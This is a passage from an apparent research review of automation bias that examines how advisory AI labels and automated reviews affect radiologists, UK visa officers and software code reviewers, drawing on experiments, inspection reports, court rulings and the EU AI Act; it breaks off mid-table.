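The readers in these experiments could only infer an all-clear from a missing mark. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues instead gave radiologists an explicit suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the design. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and believed that a new AI product had supplied the ratings. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

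| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The drops in accuracy overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they are measured from accuracy with right suggestions (the first column), which presumably helped, rather than from accuracy with no suggestion. The figures also count every wrong rating, so they do not show how many of the errors were missed cancers.

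The closest laboratory equivalent of a "low risk" label is in Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. In the first session they worked alone. In the other three, each image had the label "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the corner, and the experimenter read it aloud. The radiologists thought the labels came from AI programs, but the researchers had chosen them and had made 12 of the 90 wrong. Four of the 12 wrong labels were "Normal" on X-rays of patients with lung cancer.

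The radiologists missed 2.7% of the cancers on those four X-rays when they worked alone. With the AI's verdict, they missed 33.0% when told that it would stay in the patient's file and 26.7% when told that it would be deleted. In the last session, the verdict again stayed on file, but the AI also drew a box around the suspicious area in every image it called abnormal, and the radiologists missed 20.7%.

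Bernstein and colleagues conclude that deleting the AI's verdict reduces the harm, because a radiologist is less willing to contradict the AI if the file will show the disagreement. Their data do not establish this for missed cancers, where the difference between 33.0% and 26.7% was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). With five radiologists each reading four X-rays per session, that difference amounts to about one reading in 20. The evidence is better for false alarms. When the AI wrongly said "Abnormal", radiologists ordered an unnecessary follow-up in 86.0% of cases if the verdict stayed on file and 80.5% if it did not (p = 0.03). This matters for software teams because a label on a pull request normally stays there, and a manager can later see who overruled it.

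The benefit of the box is harder to interpret because the box never appeared on the four misleading X-rays, which the AI had called normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes made the abnormal images quicker to search, leaving the radiologists more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

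Three of these experiments compare wrong output with no output at all, and they agree fairly well despite the different software:

| Experiment | Software's error | Cancers caught without software | Cancers caught with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | No mark on the image | 46% | 21% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, verdict kept on file | "Normal" on the image | 97% | 67% |
| Taib and colleagues | Cancer not detected | 71% (median) | 39% (median) |

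In each case, wrong output lowered performance by between 25 and 32 percentage points. Radiologists working alone found Bernstein's X-rays easy to read, so the harm is not confined to borderline cases. In all three research groups' tests, about half the cases or more were cancers, the software failed often, and no patient's health depended on the answers. It is unclear which way these conditions bias the results. Readers who expect many cancers may search harder than they would at work, but they may also take a test less seriously than a real patient.

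### Fewer readers, then none

If radiologists rarely find cancer in scans that software tags as normal, a screening programme could stop having them read those scans. In PRAIM, one radiologist would have had to read about 7,700 tagged scans for each cancer found in them, or some 84 hours' work at the average reading time. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

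A Swedish trial reduced the number of readers for scans that AI rated low-risk from two to one. Unlike the German radiologists, the Swedish researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. They also followed the women for two years, so they could count interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those that readers missed. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the readers, so these rates reflect the whole system, not the low-risk rating alone.

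Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, went further in a trial of 31,301 women, published in March 2026. Under their AI strategy, no radiologist read the scans that the software rated low-risk, and two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. For every 1,000 women, cancers detected rose from 6.3 to 7.3 and recalls rose from 48 to 55. Both increases came from two-dimensional mammograms, while the rates for three-dimensional scans stayed about the same.

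According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, every scan in the trial also went through standard double reading, so no woman depended on the software alone. The researchers therefore compared two strategies on the same scans, which avoids the self-selection that complicated PRAIM. Scans left unread under the AI strategy could not add to the number of cancers it found, so the whole gain must have come from the third of scans that radiologists did read.

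The software in Córdoba acted as a gate, so no radiologist read the scans it rated normal. This removes the risk that a "normal" tag will make a radiologist careless, but any cancer in a wrongly rated scan goes undetected until symptoms appear or the next screening finds it. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the Spanish researchers call for automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance before any screening programme leaves such scans unread.

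## Visa applications rated green, and how the law treats advisory scores

The German radiologists chose how long to look at a scan tagged "normal", whereas managers in the UK's visa offices made lighter scrutiny part of the job. Between 2015 and 2020 the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, used software called the streaming tool to rate visa applications green, amber or red. Officials called the rating a guide, and an officer still decided every application, so a green rating was an advisory safety label. But the rating also determined how many applications managers expected an officer to decide in a day and which decisions the managers had to check.

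### Ratings, targets and grant rates

David Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined the tool at the visa offices in Istanbul and in Croydon, south London. In *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, Bolt (2017) explains that the tool used yes/no questions to sort applications. Green meant low risk, typically with evidence that the applicant had followed the rules before. Amber meant limited or evenly balanced evidence, and red meant that refusal was more likely.

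The table gives Croydon's figures for visit visas. The applications and grant rates are from January and February 2017, and the last column is an eight-hour shift divided by the daily target.

| Rating | Applications | Granted | Daily target per officer | Minutes per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.36% | 75 | 6.4 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.08% | 35 | 13.7 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.59% | 25 | 19.2 |

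Red applications made up 27% of the total but would have taken 47% of the officers' time at these rates. Green ones made up 57% and would have taken a third. This division is reasonable if the ratings are accurate. Amber and red applications also needed extra work, such as verifying documents or phoning an employer, so officers would have spent longer on them even without a target. But an officer who stopped to question a green application fell behind on the day's count, so the target discouraged the second look that an advisory label is supposed to allow.

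Officers' actual pace could differ from the targets. In Istanbul the target for green applications was 70 a day, but in late 2016 officers averaged 137 decisions a day across all ratings, or just over three minutes each. Senior managers told Bolt's inspectors that they had borrowed some staff and that others may have worked slightly longer days. In a reply to a newspaper story, the Home Office (2017) said there was no evidence that such targets affected the quality of decisions. Croydon staff repeatedly told the inspectors that the office put quantity before quality, but neither they nor the Home Office had measured the effect on quality.

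### Which decisions managers checked

An officer needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, and refusals of green applications also went to a manager. Managers did not have to review decisions that followed the rating, except as part of general quality checks.

In January and February 2017, officers in Croydon made more than 3,600 visit-visa decisions that went against a green or red rating. The office had five managers to check them, instead of the agreed eight. The roughly 13,000 green applications that officers granted, 55% of all decisions, needed no such check. Managers were also supposed to review random samples, but those in Croydon said they had been unable to review any.

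The rule makes sense for catching officers' mistakes, since a decision that conflicts with an accurate rating is more likely to be wrong, but it can't catch the tool's mistakes if the officer repeats them. At the online shop, the equivalent rule would send a "low risk" pull request to a second reviewer only if the first rejected it. The change with the loosened check would then go through on one approval. The rule also made disagreeing with the tool more work than agreeing with it, and in the emissions experiment people flagged fewer figures when flagging meant extra work.

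Decisions were also hard to check later. Under the guidance, officers were to keep no copies of documents when they granted a green application, and to justify the decision in a note instead. Inspectors read 40 of Croydon's notes on granted visit visas and found 25 incomplete or generic. Thirteen used much the same template, which recorded the rating and the officer's satisfaction with the evidence but did not describe the evidence. None of the 40 notes from Istanbul had this fault, so the tool alone did not cause it.

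Staff told the inspectors they understood that the rating was only a guide, and managers called it an indicator of risk. But when the inspectors disputed specific decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. In one case, an officer granted a visa after wrongly noting that the applicant's sponsor was a UK citizen. The sponsor had only limited permission to stay. The Home Office admitted the error but defended the decision as correct, pointing out that the tool had rated the application low-risk. This later defence does not prove that the rating influenced the officer, but officers have a reason to follow the rating if it can excuse a poor decision.

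### Do the grant rates show bias?

Bolt was concerned about confirmation bias, in which an officer looks for evidence that supports the rating and gives too little weight to evidence against it. He warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool", but did not find that it had.

The gap of 48 percentage points between the grant rates for green and red applications doesn't show whether the ratings influenced officers. A tool that accurately predicted who met the immigration rules would produce a similar gap even if officers never saw its ratings. Officers granted almost half of the red applications, so they are unlikely to have followed the ratings blindly. But the ratings may still have led them to refuse some red applicants they would otherwise have accepted, or to accept some green applicants they would otherwise have questioned. As with the tagged mammograms, only a comparison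 of decisions made with and without the ratings could show this.

Croydon once came close to such a comparison by accident. Staff said that temporarily deleting one question from the tool had turned some applications amber that would normally have been green. If officers had refused more of these than of similar applications rated green, the cause would have been the amber rating or the extra checks that came with it. Bolt does not give a grant rate for the applications that turned amber.

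The closest thing to an error count comes from the inspectors' own review of files. In the files they requested before visiting the two offices, they disputed three of 153 grants and 11 of 157 refusals. These figures do not suggest that officers granted visas carelessly, but the sample mixed all the ratings and included applications to settle in the UK. In 35 of the sample's 160 visit-visa files, inspectors could not confirm from the surviving documents that the decision was reasonable. They would find it especially hard to spot a wrongly approved green application this way, because guidance told officers to keep no documents for it.

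By the time of a second inspection, the tool added up scores for factors such as nationality, age, occupation and travel history. In *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, Bolt (2020) was confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically, and he watched one officer grant two of them after examining the evidence. But given the daily targets and the limited checking, he was unsure whether officers judged every green application on its merits. They were granting 99.5% of green applications for African visitor visas, compared with 55% of red ones.

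The Home Office's internal guidance was inconsistent about expected grant rates. One part told offices not to set them for each colour, because this could lead to unconscious bias. Another part said that officers should normally grant green applications, and that refusals should be minimal if the tool was working properly. A low refusal rate would then seem to confirm that the tool was accurate, even if officers refused few green applications only because they expected them to be safe.

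### The Home Office's reply and the legal challenge

In its formal reply to the 2017 report, the Home Office rejected the recommendation on confirmation bias. It said that officers assessed every application against the immigration rules, whatever its rating, and that a new review system, introduced in April 2017, included daily random checks that would cover granted green applications. Such checks could have revealed errors that the tool and the officer shared, if managers had had time to do them. But Bolt's second report shows that the Home Office allowed some offices to do lighter reviews because they were short of managers. In the summer of 2018, Croydon had eight senior staff to review the decisions of 45 people, and they could manage only "light-touch" reviews.

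In June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and justice, began a legal challenge, asking the High Court to declare the tool unlawful (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*). Their main complaint was that it discriminated by nationality. *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2020) explains why they thought the discrimination reinforced itself. A refused visa counted against the applicant's nationality. Enough refusals could put that nationality on a list that led to red ratings, and officers refused red applications more often. A code-review label could develop the same fault if its makers trained it on approvals that an earlier version had influenced.

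The claimants also argued that the ratings caused confirmation bias. They pointed to the difference in grant rates, which is weak evidence for the reasons above, and to Bolt's first report. Foxglove cited that report as saying that the tool had become a de facto decision-making tool, but Bolt had only warned that it might. A Home Office spokesperson said in IT Pro's *Streaming AI for visa applications is biased, rights group claims* that the department used the tool only to allocate applications, not to decide them.

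The Home Office agreed before any hearing to stop using the tool from 7 August 2020, so no court ruled on whether the ratings had swayed officers. Its lawyers wrote that the redesign would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, but that the government did not accept the allegations. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls the case the first successful judicial review of a UK government algorithm.

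### Complexity in place of risk

The replacement sorts applications by complexity. Its first version classed an application as "non-complex" if it met at least three of four conditions, such as recent travel to certain countries or two years in work. Junior officers decide non-complex applications and more senior officers decide the rest. The Home Office left nationality out at first but brought it back in 2021 under a ministerial authorisation.

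*An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) reports a manager's view that the new system was fairer because, under the old one, "red was refuse and green was issue". This is one person's recollection, but it contradicts what the Home Office had said for years. Neal's inspectors read 100 files and found no sign in 81% of them that the sorting had influenced the decision. In the other 19%, the officer had noted taking the result into account, which staff described as standard wording. Officers also said they ignored the result. This evidence is limited, because a file can't show how carefully someone read an application, and people can't reliably report how carefully they check.

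The junior officers' behaviour is more informative. Of about 3,600 applications received on one day in November 2022 that the system had apparently sorted as non-complex, they passed 529, or 15%, to a senior colleague, even though referrals did not count towards their daily targets. Some of these referrals may have been unnecessary, but the officers were clearly not accepting every label.

The targets still depended on the label, at 40 to 50 decisions a day for junior officers and 25 for senior ones. The review rule had improved on paper, since reviewers now had to check 10% of both complex and non-complex decisions each day, and decisions that agreed with the software were no longer exempt. But Neal found that offices did fewer reviews when they had many new staff, which is also when mistakes are most likely.

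### When a score counts as the decision

The Home Office argued that its tool allocated applications and an officer decided them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected a similar argument about credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, and a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving such a score. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, but the bank decided whether to grant the loan.

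If the score counted only as a preparatory step, neither company might have to answer for an automated decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' concern that this would leave a gap in legal protection. The judges therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU describes such scoring as prohibited in principle, although the GDPR allows exceptions.

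The judges looked at how people use a score, whatever its official status, but they left open how to prove strong reliance. They relied on the German court's description of what lenders do (Verfassungsblog, 2023), which was that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A bank that carefully examined every applicant and happened to agree with an accurate score would produce the same pattern. The streaming tool's grant rates are hard to interpret for the same reason.

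Croydon's officers granted almost half of the red applications, so the red rating would not obviously meet the "almost all cases" description. The green rating comes much closer, but an applicant who receives a visa has little reason to sue. Someone harmed by a wrong approval is usually a third party, like the online shop's customers. Article 22 protects the person the decision is about, and approving a pull request is seldom a decision about a person.

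### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with over-reliance more directly. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and to disregard or override its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term used in the Act, particularly when the system gives people information or recommendations for a decision.

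Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since teaching students about it did not reduce the number of events they missed in the flight simulation. Article 14 also sets no minimum time per case. An office could explain automation bias to its staff, give them a button to override the software and still expect 75 decisions a day.

Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to uses such as credit scoring and visa decisions from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Anyone relying on the rule will need to check which date is in force.

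Most coding agents fall outside Article 14 on either date. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose, and its list covers areas such as recruitment, credit, policing and migration, but not writing or reviewing ordinary software. An agent could still be covered if its supplier intends it to be a safety component in, say, an electricity network, or to evaluate employees' performance. If an agent only writes part of a credit-scoring program, Article 14 applies to the scoring program, not to how the developers review the agent's pull requests.

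## Code reviewers who start from an automated review

Code review is easier to test than visa decisions, because researchers can plant faults in a program and record which ones each reviewer misses. Several groups have studied what reviewers do when a machine or a colleague first gives them a list of problems, a suggested fix or a note saying that AI wrote the code. None of these experiments used a bare "probably safe" label, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety labels.

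### Three ways to start a review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers, with 11 years of programming experience on average, review short programs. The researchers chose six programs, such as a stopwatch and a number converter, prepared each in Java and in Python, and planted 48 issues across the 12 versions. Most of the issues made the code slower, messier or harder to maintain, and roughly three in ten made the program work incorrectly. In one version, for example, the converter used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

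Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. In one, they started without a review. In another, they started with a review by GPT-4, whose comments were attached to the code in their editor. They could keep, reword or delete these comments and add their own. In the third, the researchers wrote a review that named every planted issue, had ChatGPT reword it and told the developers that it was automated. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

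| | No automated review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| All issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the automated review (mean) | none to keep | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Distinct lines commented on in all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
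| Confidence in own review, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

### Half the planted issues, with or without help

On average, GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted issues, and developers kept 89% of what GPT-4 had listed. But they finished with a median of 50% of the planted issues, the same as developers who had started from scratch. So for every 100 planted issues, GPT-4 supplied about 42 and the developers added about eight of the other 58, or about 12 if they deleted a tenth of GPT-4's correct comments. If they had found half of the other 58, the rate at which unaided developers found issues overall, they would have finished at about 71%. These estimates are rough because they combine an average with a median.

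Tufano and colleagues conclude that seeing the automated review first biased the developers. But as with the mammograms, there is a possible explanation that doesn't involve bias. GPT-4 may have missed only the hard issues, in which case the unaided developers found the same 42 and the same eight. Alberdi and colleagues could check this by comparing readers on only the missed cancers, but Tufano and colleagues compare only the totals.

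*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that human reviewers and ChatGPT find mostly the same issues. On 179 real pull requests, ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that human reviewers had made, and about 40% of the extra issues it raised were meaningful. If people and ChatGPT tend to find different issues, combining their reviews should increase the total number found. Comments on a real project may depend on knowing its history, though, so the overlap could be larger for a stopwatch program that anyone can understand.

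The sample is also too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. Tufano and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error runs from about halving the odds to about doubling them.

### Where the developers commented

The comments are better evidence that GPT-4 steered the developers. Each developer commented on about as many lines with an automated review as without one. But the unaided developers together covered 484 different lines, while those who started from GPT-4's reviews covered only 371 because they commented on many of the same lines. For example, three unaided developers who reviewed the Java number converter reported eight issues on lines that only one of them commented on. Three developers who started from GPT-4's review reported three such issues.

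Part of this overlap is automatic, because two developers who keep the same GPT-4 comment both count as commenting on that line, however carefully they read the rest. Developers with GPT-4's review added an average of only 4.7 issues of their own, while unaided developers reported 7.7, which is better evidence that the review steered their attention. Even this gap overstates the effect, because nobody needs to write up a problem that is already on the list. The researchers recorded comments and editor activity but not eye movements, so they can't tell whether a developer skimmed the unmarked lines or read them and saw nothing wrong.

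The overlap is itself a problem for a team, because a second reviewer is useful mainly for noticing what the first one missed, and is less likely to do so if both began with the same list. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code first, then use the automated review as a further check.

### Longer reviews and no more confidence

Developers with an automated review took longer on average, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Even the complete review, in which every comment was correct, saved no time, because developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. They spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes when they wrote everything themselves.

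This is the opposite of what happened with the South Korean chest X-rays, where radiologists read a normal image faster when they could see that the software had passed it. A list of problems gives a reviewer more to do than an all-clear, which suggests that nothing needs doing. The developers also did not spend measurably less time on the code itself. If GPT-4 did distract them from other faults, it probably influenced what they looked for rather than making them stop sooner.

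The extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 (can be left unfixed) to 3 (must be fixed before approval). The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra issues found by unaided developers 1.8, and GPT-4's extra issues 1.6. The two raters agreed only modestly, but the contrast is clear in individual cases. For example, GPT-4 suggested explanatory comments for code that was already clear but missed the converter's base-8 bug. The prompt asked for "a detailed code review", which may have encouraged such unnecessary suggestions.

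Developers with the complete review reported nearly all the planted issues and rated their confidence at 3.8 out of 5. Unaided developers reported half of the issues and rated their confidence at 3.5, and this difference in confidence could be due to chance. So a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to how much she has missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest that confidence depends on understanding the program, and that pointing out problems does not help a reviewer understand it.

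### Better models since GPT-4

GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models would probably identify far more than 42% of these issues. The complete review gives an idea of the effect, since developers kept practically everything in it and their catch rate rose to match. But that review covered every planted issue and all its comments were correct, so developers could not follow a wrong comment or overlook a planted issue that the tool had missed. As a tool improves, it misses fewer faults, but how the reviewer handles the remaining ones matters more because only she can catch them.

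Newer research has not replaced the experiment. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of AI review agents published in October, still cites it as controlled evidence on how automated reviews affect developers. It also cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many automated comments but pull requests took longer to close on average. But *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant shortened the average review by 23%, so the finding that automated reviews save no time may not hold for newer tools that developers use every day. Neither speed result shows whether more faults got through review.

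Outside the laboratory, people are also less willing to accept automated comments than the 89% figure suggests. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, found that projects adopted only 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a lower rate than for human reviewers' suggestions. The two figures measure different decisions, since a reviewer can keep a comment by doing nothing, while adopting a suggestion means changing the code.

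Developers themselves report both benefits and worries. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, 82% of whom had used AI for reviewing. Among those who answered the relevant questions:

- 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse.
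- 57% had used AI-generated comments to understand a pull request or to guide their attention.
- 54% said that, at least half the time, AI comments did not catch all the important issues.
- 46% worried, at least half the time, that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI.

The 57% openly describe what Tufano and colleagues inferred from the comments. Such a tool is partly meant to guide attention, which does harm only if the reviewer misses faults elsewhere that she would otherwise have found. Newman and colleagues found strategies that developers considered helpful for every major difficulty with AI reviews except overreliance.

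Developers may also prefer to start from an AI review, even though this carries a greater risk of steering them. Developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that presented an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that they generally preferred the first, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

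### A comment from a colleague

An earlier experiment found much less evidence that existing comments distract reviewers. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) gave 85 developers one of two code changes, each with three planted bugs, two of them of the same type. Half the developers, chosen at random, saw a comment from a supposed earlier reviewer that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers counted who found the other similar bug and who found the unrelated one.

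| Bug to find | Found by those who saw the comment | Found by those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| First change: same type as the comment (unchecked empty value) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change: unrelated bug | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change: same type as the comment (special case in the logic) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change: unrelated bug | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

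Only the first row shows a statistically significant difference. Programmers rarely check whether a function has received an empty value, because they expect the calling code to have checked already. A comment about one missing check made reviewers look for another. Developers already look for faulty logic, so a comment about it had no clear effect. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as reminders and do not distract reviewers from other bugs.

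Only the first half of that conclusion is well supported. Developers who had seen a comment found fewer of the unrelated bugs in both changes, 63% overall compared with 71% for the others. With so few people, that gap could easily be chance, but it could equally be a real loss. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample would reveal at most a trivial effect. But the rate fell from 82% to 67% in the first change, and a real drop of that size would not be trivial if the unrelated bug exposed customers' addresses.

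The number of comments may also explain why the two experiments point in different directions. About nine comments spread over a short program look like a finished review, whereas a single comment obviously leaves the rest of the review to be done. No experiment has tested this by varying the number of comments.

Either way, the reminder effect depends on the comment's content. At the online shop, a comment about a missing permission check in one file might prompt the reviewer to look for the loosened check in another. A "low risk" label doesn't name a type of fault, so it can't remind her to look for one. Spadini's experiment therefore shows a benefit that a bare safety label lacks, but it provides little evidence about the harm such a label might do.

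### Code marked as written by AI

Reviewers seem to look longer at code when a label says that AI generated it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. In two of the files, a highlighted header said that an AI tool had generated one passage. People had written all the code, and the researchers rotated the headers so that some participants saw a passage with the header and others saw it without. Any difference in reading therefore came from the header.

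Participants looked at marked passages for longer, and the difference grew with the complexity of the code. The header made no meaningful difference for very short passages. It added about five seconds for a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds to review, and about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%, for a 25-line passage. Twenty of the 32 participants said afterwards that their approach had not changed, but even they tended to give the marked code some extra attention.

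The title's "same scrutiny" refers to a second measure, the length of the jumps that the eyes make between resting points. Short jumps suggest close, line-by-line reading, and jump length did not change. Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on the code without reviewing it more thoroughly. But a reader who looks at the same lines for 60% longer may well be thinking harder about them, and an earlier study that the paper cites found that people who looked longer at faulty code also found more bugs. The researchers planted faults in the files but chose not to measure who found them, so the experiment can't settle whether the extra time helped participants find faults.

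The header's contents may also explain some of that time. The header included the instruction the programmer had supposedly given the AI tool, and 14 participants used this in their review. Several went back and forth between the instruction and the code to check that they matched. A label that said only "written by AI" would not have given them an instruction to check the code against.

The experiment offers little evidence about safety labels beyond showing that a short header can change how people read identical code. The direction of the change probably depends on what the header suggests. Many participants distrusted AI, so the header worked as a mild warning, while a "low risk" label would presumably reassure reviewers. An agent's pull request can carry both, and nobody has measured which influences the reviewer more.

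### Suggested fixes at Meta

The experiments by Tufano, Spadini, Khojah and their colleagues took place outside people's normal work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials that Meta ran in its own code review system in late 2024. When a reviewer asked for a correction, the AI model GPT-4o wrote a patch, a small code edit intended to make that correction. The patch was meant for the author of the change, but in the first trial the reviewer saw it too.

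| Compared with reviews without AI patches | Patch visible to the reviewer | Patch collapsed for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Time the change spent in review | +5.5% | +0.4% |
| Time reviewers spent looking at the change | +6.7% | +1.2% |
| Total time until the change was closed | +3.0% (not significant) | +0.3% |

Reviewers told the researchers that they felt they had to check any visible patch before accepting the change. In the second trial, the system hid the patch until reviewers clicked to see it, and none of the remaining differences was statistically significant. Code authors accepted 10.5% of the patches the system could have offered, compared with 10.7% before.

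Reviewers did not simply trust the patches, even though the system generally showed only those that had passed automated checks. But a patch is new code that someone must take responsibility for, which gives people a reason to check it. A safety label can make them feel less obliged to check, because it suggests that someone or something already has.

Meta called these "safety trials" because the researchers wanted to make sure the tool did not slow anyone down. The researchers did not count faults, so it is unclear whether reviewers wasted the extra minutes in the first trial or used them to stop some bad patches. Collapsing the patch removed the delay, but it also left the author as the main person checking the AI's code. The trials show that a small change in what reviewers see by default can alter how they spend their time, and that a company can measure this on real work.

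### An experiment with a bare verdict

Tufano's experiment came close to testing an all-clear by accident. GPT-4 reported no issues in the Python stopwatch, although the researchers had planted four. But probably only about two developers received this empty review, since the 24 reviews were spread over 12 versions, and Tufano and colleagues do not report those developers' results separately.

A direct test could use the same programs and add a condition in which developers see only "low risk, no issues found". The label would be accurate for some programs, while others would contain planted bugs. Researchers would compare how often developers found the same bugs with and without the label. They could also use eye tracking to distinguish developers who never looked at a bug from those who looked at it but trusted the label.

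Such an experiment would need to be larger than Tufano's, whose 24 reviews per condition gave developers about 96 chances to find a planted issue. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 35% with reasonable certainty would take about 170 chances per condition, and more in practice because results from the same developer are not independent. That would still require only a few dozen more developers, for an afternoon each. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on pull requests written by AI, notes that there is still little evidence on how reviewers turn their concerns about such code into decisions.

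## Programmers whose faulty code has passed its checks

Developers were getting automated all-clears from their tests long before AI tools began rating pull requests. A pass means only that the code worked in the cases someone thought to test. The online shop's agent ran the tests before opening its pull request, but they would catch the loosened check only if one of them tried to open another customer's order. Developers often take a pass to mean more than that. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use agents, several of whom treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One explained that reviewing test results is easier than going through the code.

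Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) studied what programmers do when faulty code passes its checks. Their experiment is the closest so far to testing an advisory "safe" label on an agent's code.

### Six tasks with a coding agent

The 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that builds a waiting list. The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Each function had to pass automated checks before they could hand it over, and they could not see what the checks contained. According to the instructions, the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

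The researchers controlled the agent's first attempt at each function. In each round of three tasks, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect that the checks missed, and one with a visible defect that made the checks fail and triggered a comment describing the problem. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had actually performed.

The programmers resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in the first round, despite the disclaimer, and in 18 of 35 (51%) in the second.

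Participants did extra checks in about 92% of tasks in both rounds, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks in the second round, up from 31% in the first. By the second round, they had learned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, suspected a trap and checked the next three more thoroughly. But everyone saw the first-round results, so the improvement could also have come from practice.

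### A refund that the code ignored

One task asked for a function to calculate what each club member owes. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't count. The agent's code ignored refunds as if they were cancelled charges. For a member who was charged £40 and then refunded £40, it returned £40 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, which the code handled correctly. Participants had to test a refund or notice that the code never subtracted refunds. Nine of the 12 participants who were given this code fixed the error.

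Only one of 12 participants fixed the defect in a timetable task. The function was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged a class that ended at ten with another that began at ten. Participants spent longer on this task than on the billing one (8.7 minutes against 6.1) and were nearly as confident (4.1 out of 5 against 4.5). Results differed so much between tasks that the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

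Dissanayake and colleagues used recorded actions and messages to work out where each participant's checking broke down. The 43 unresolved defects divide as follows:

| Where the checking broke down | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
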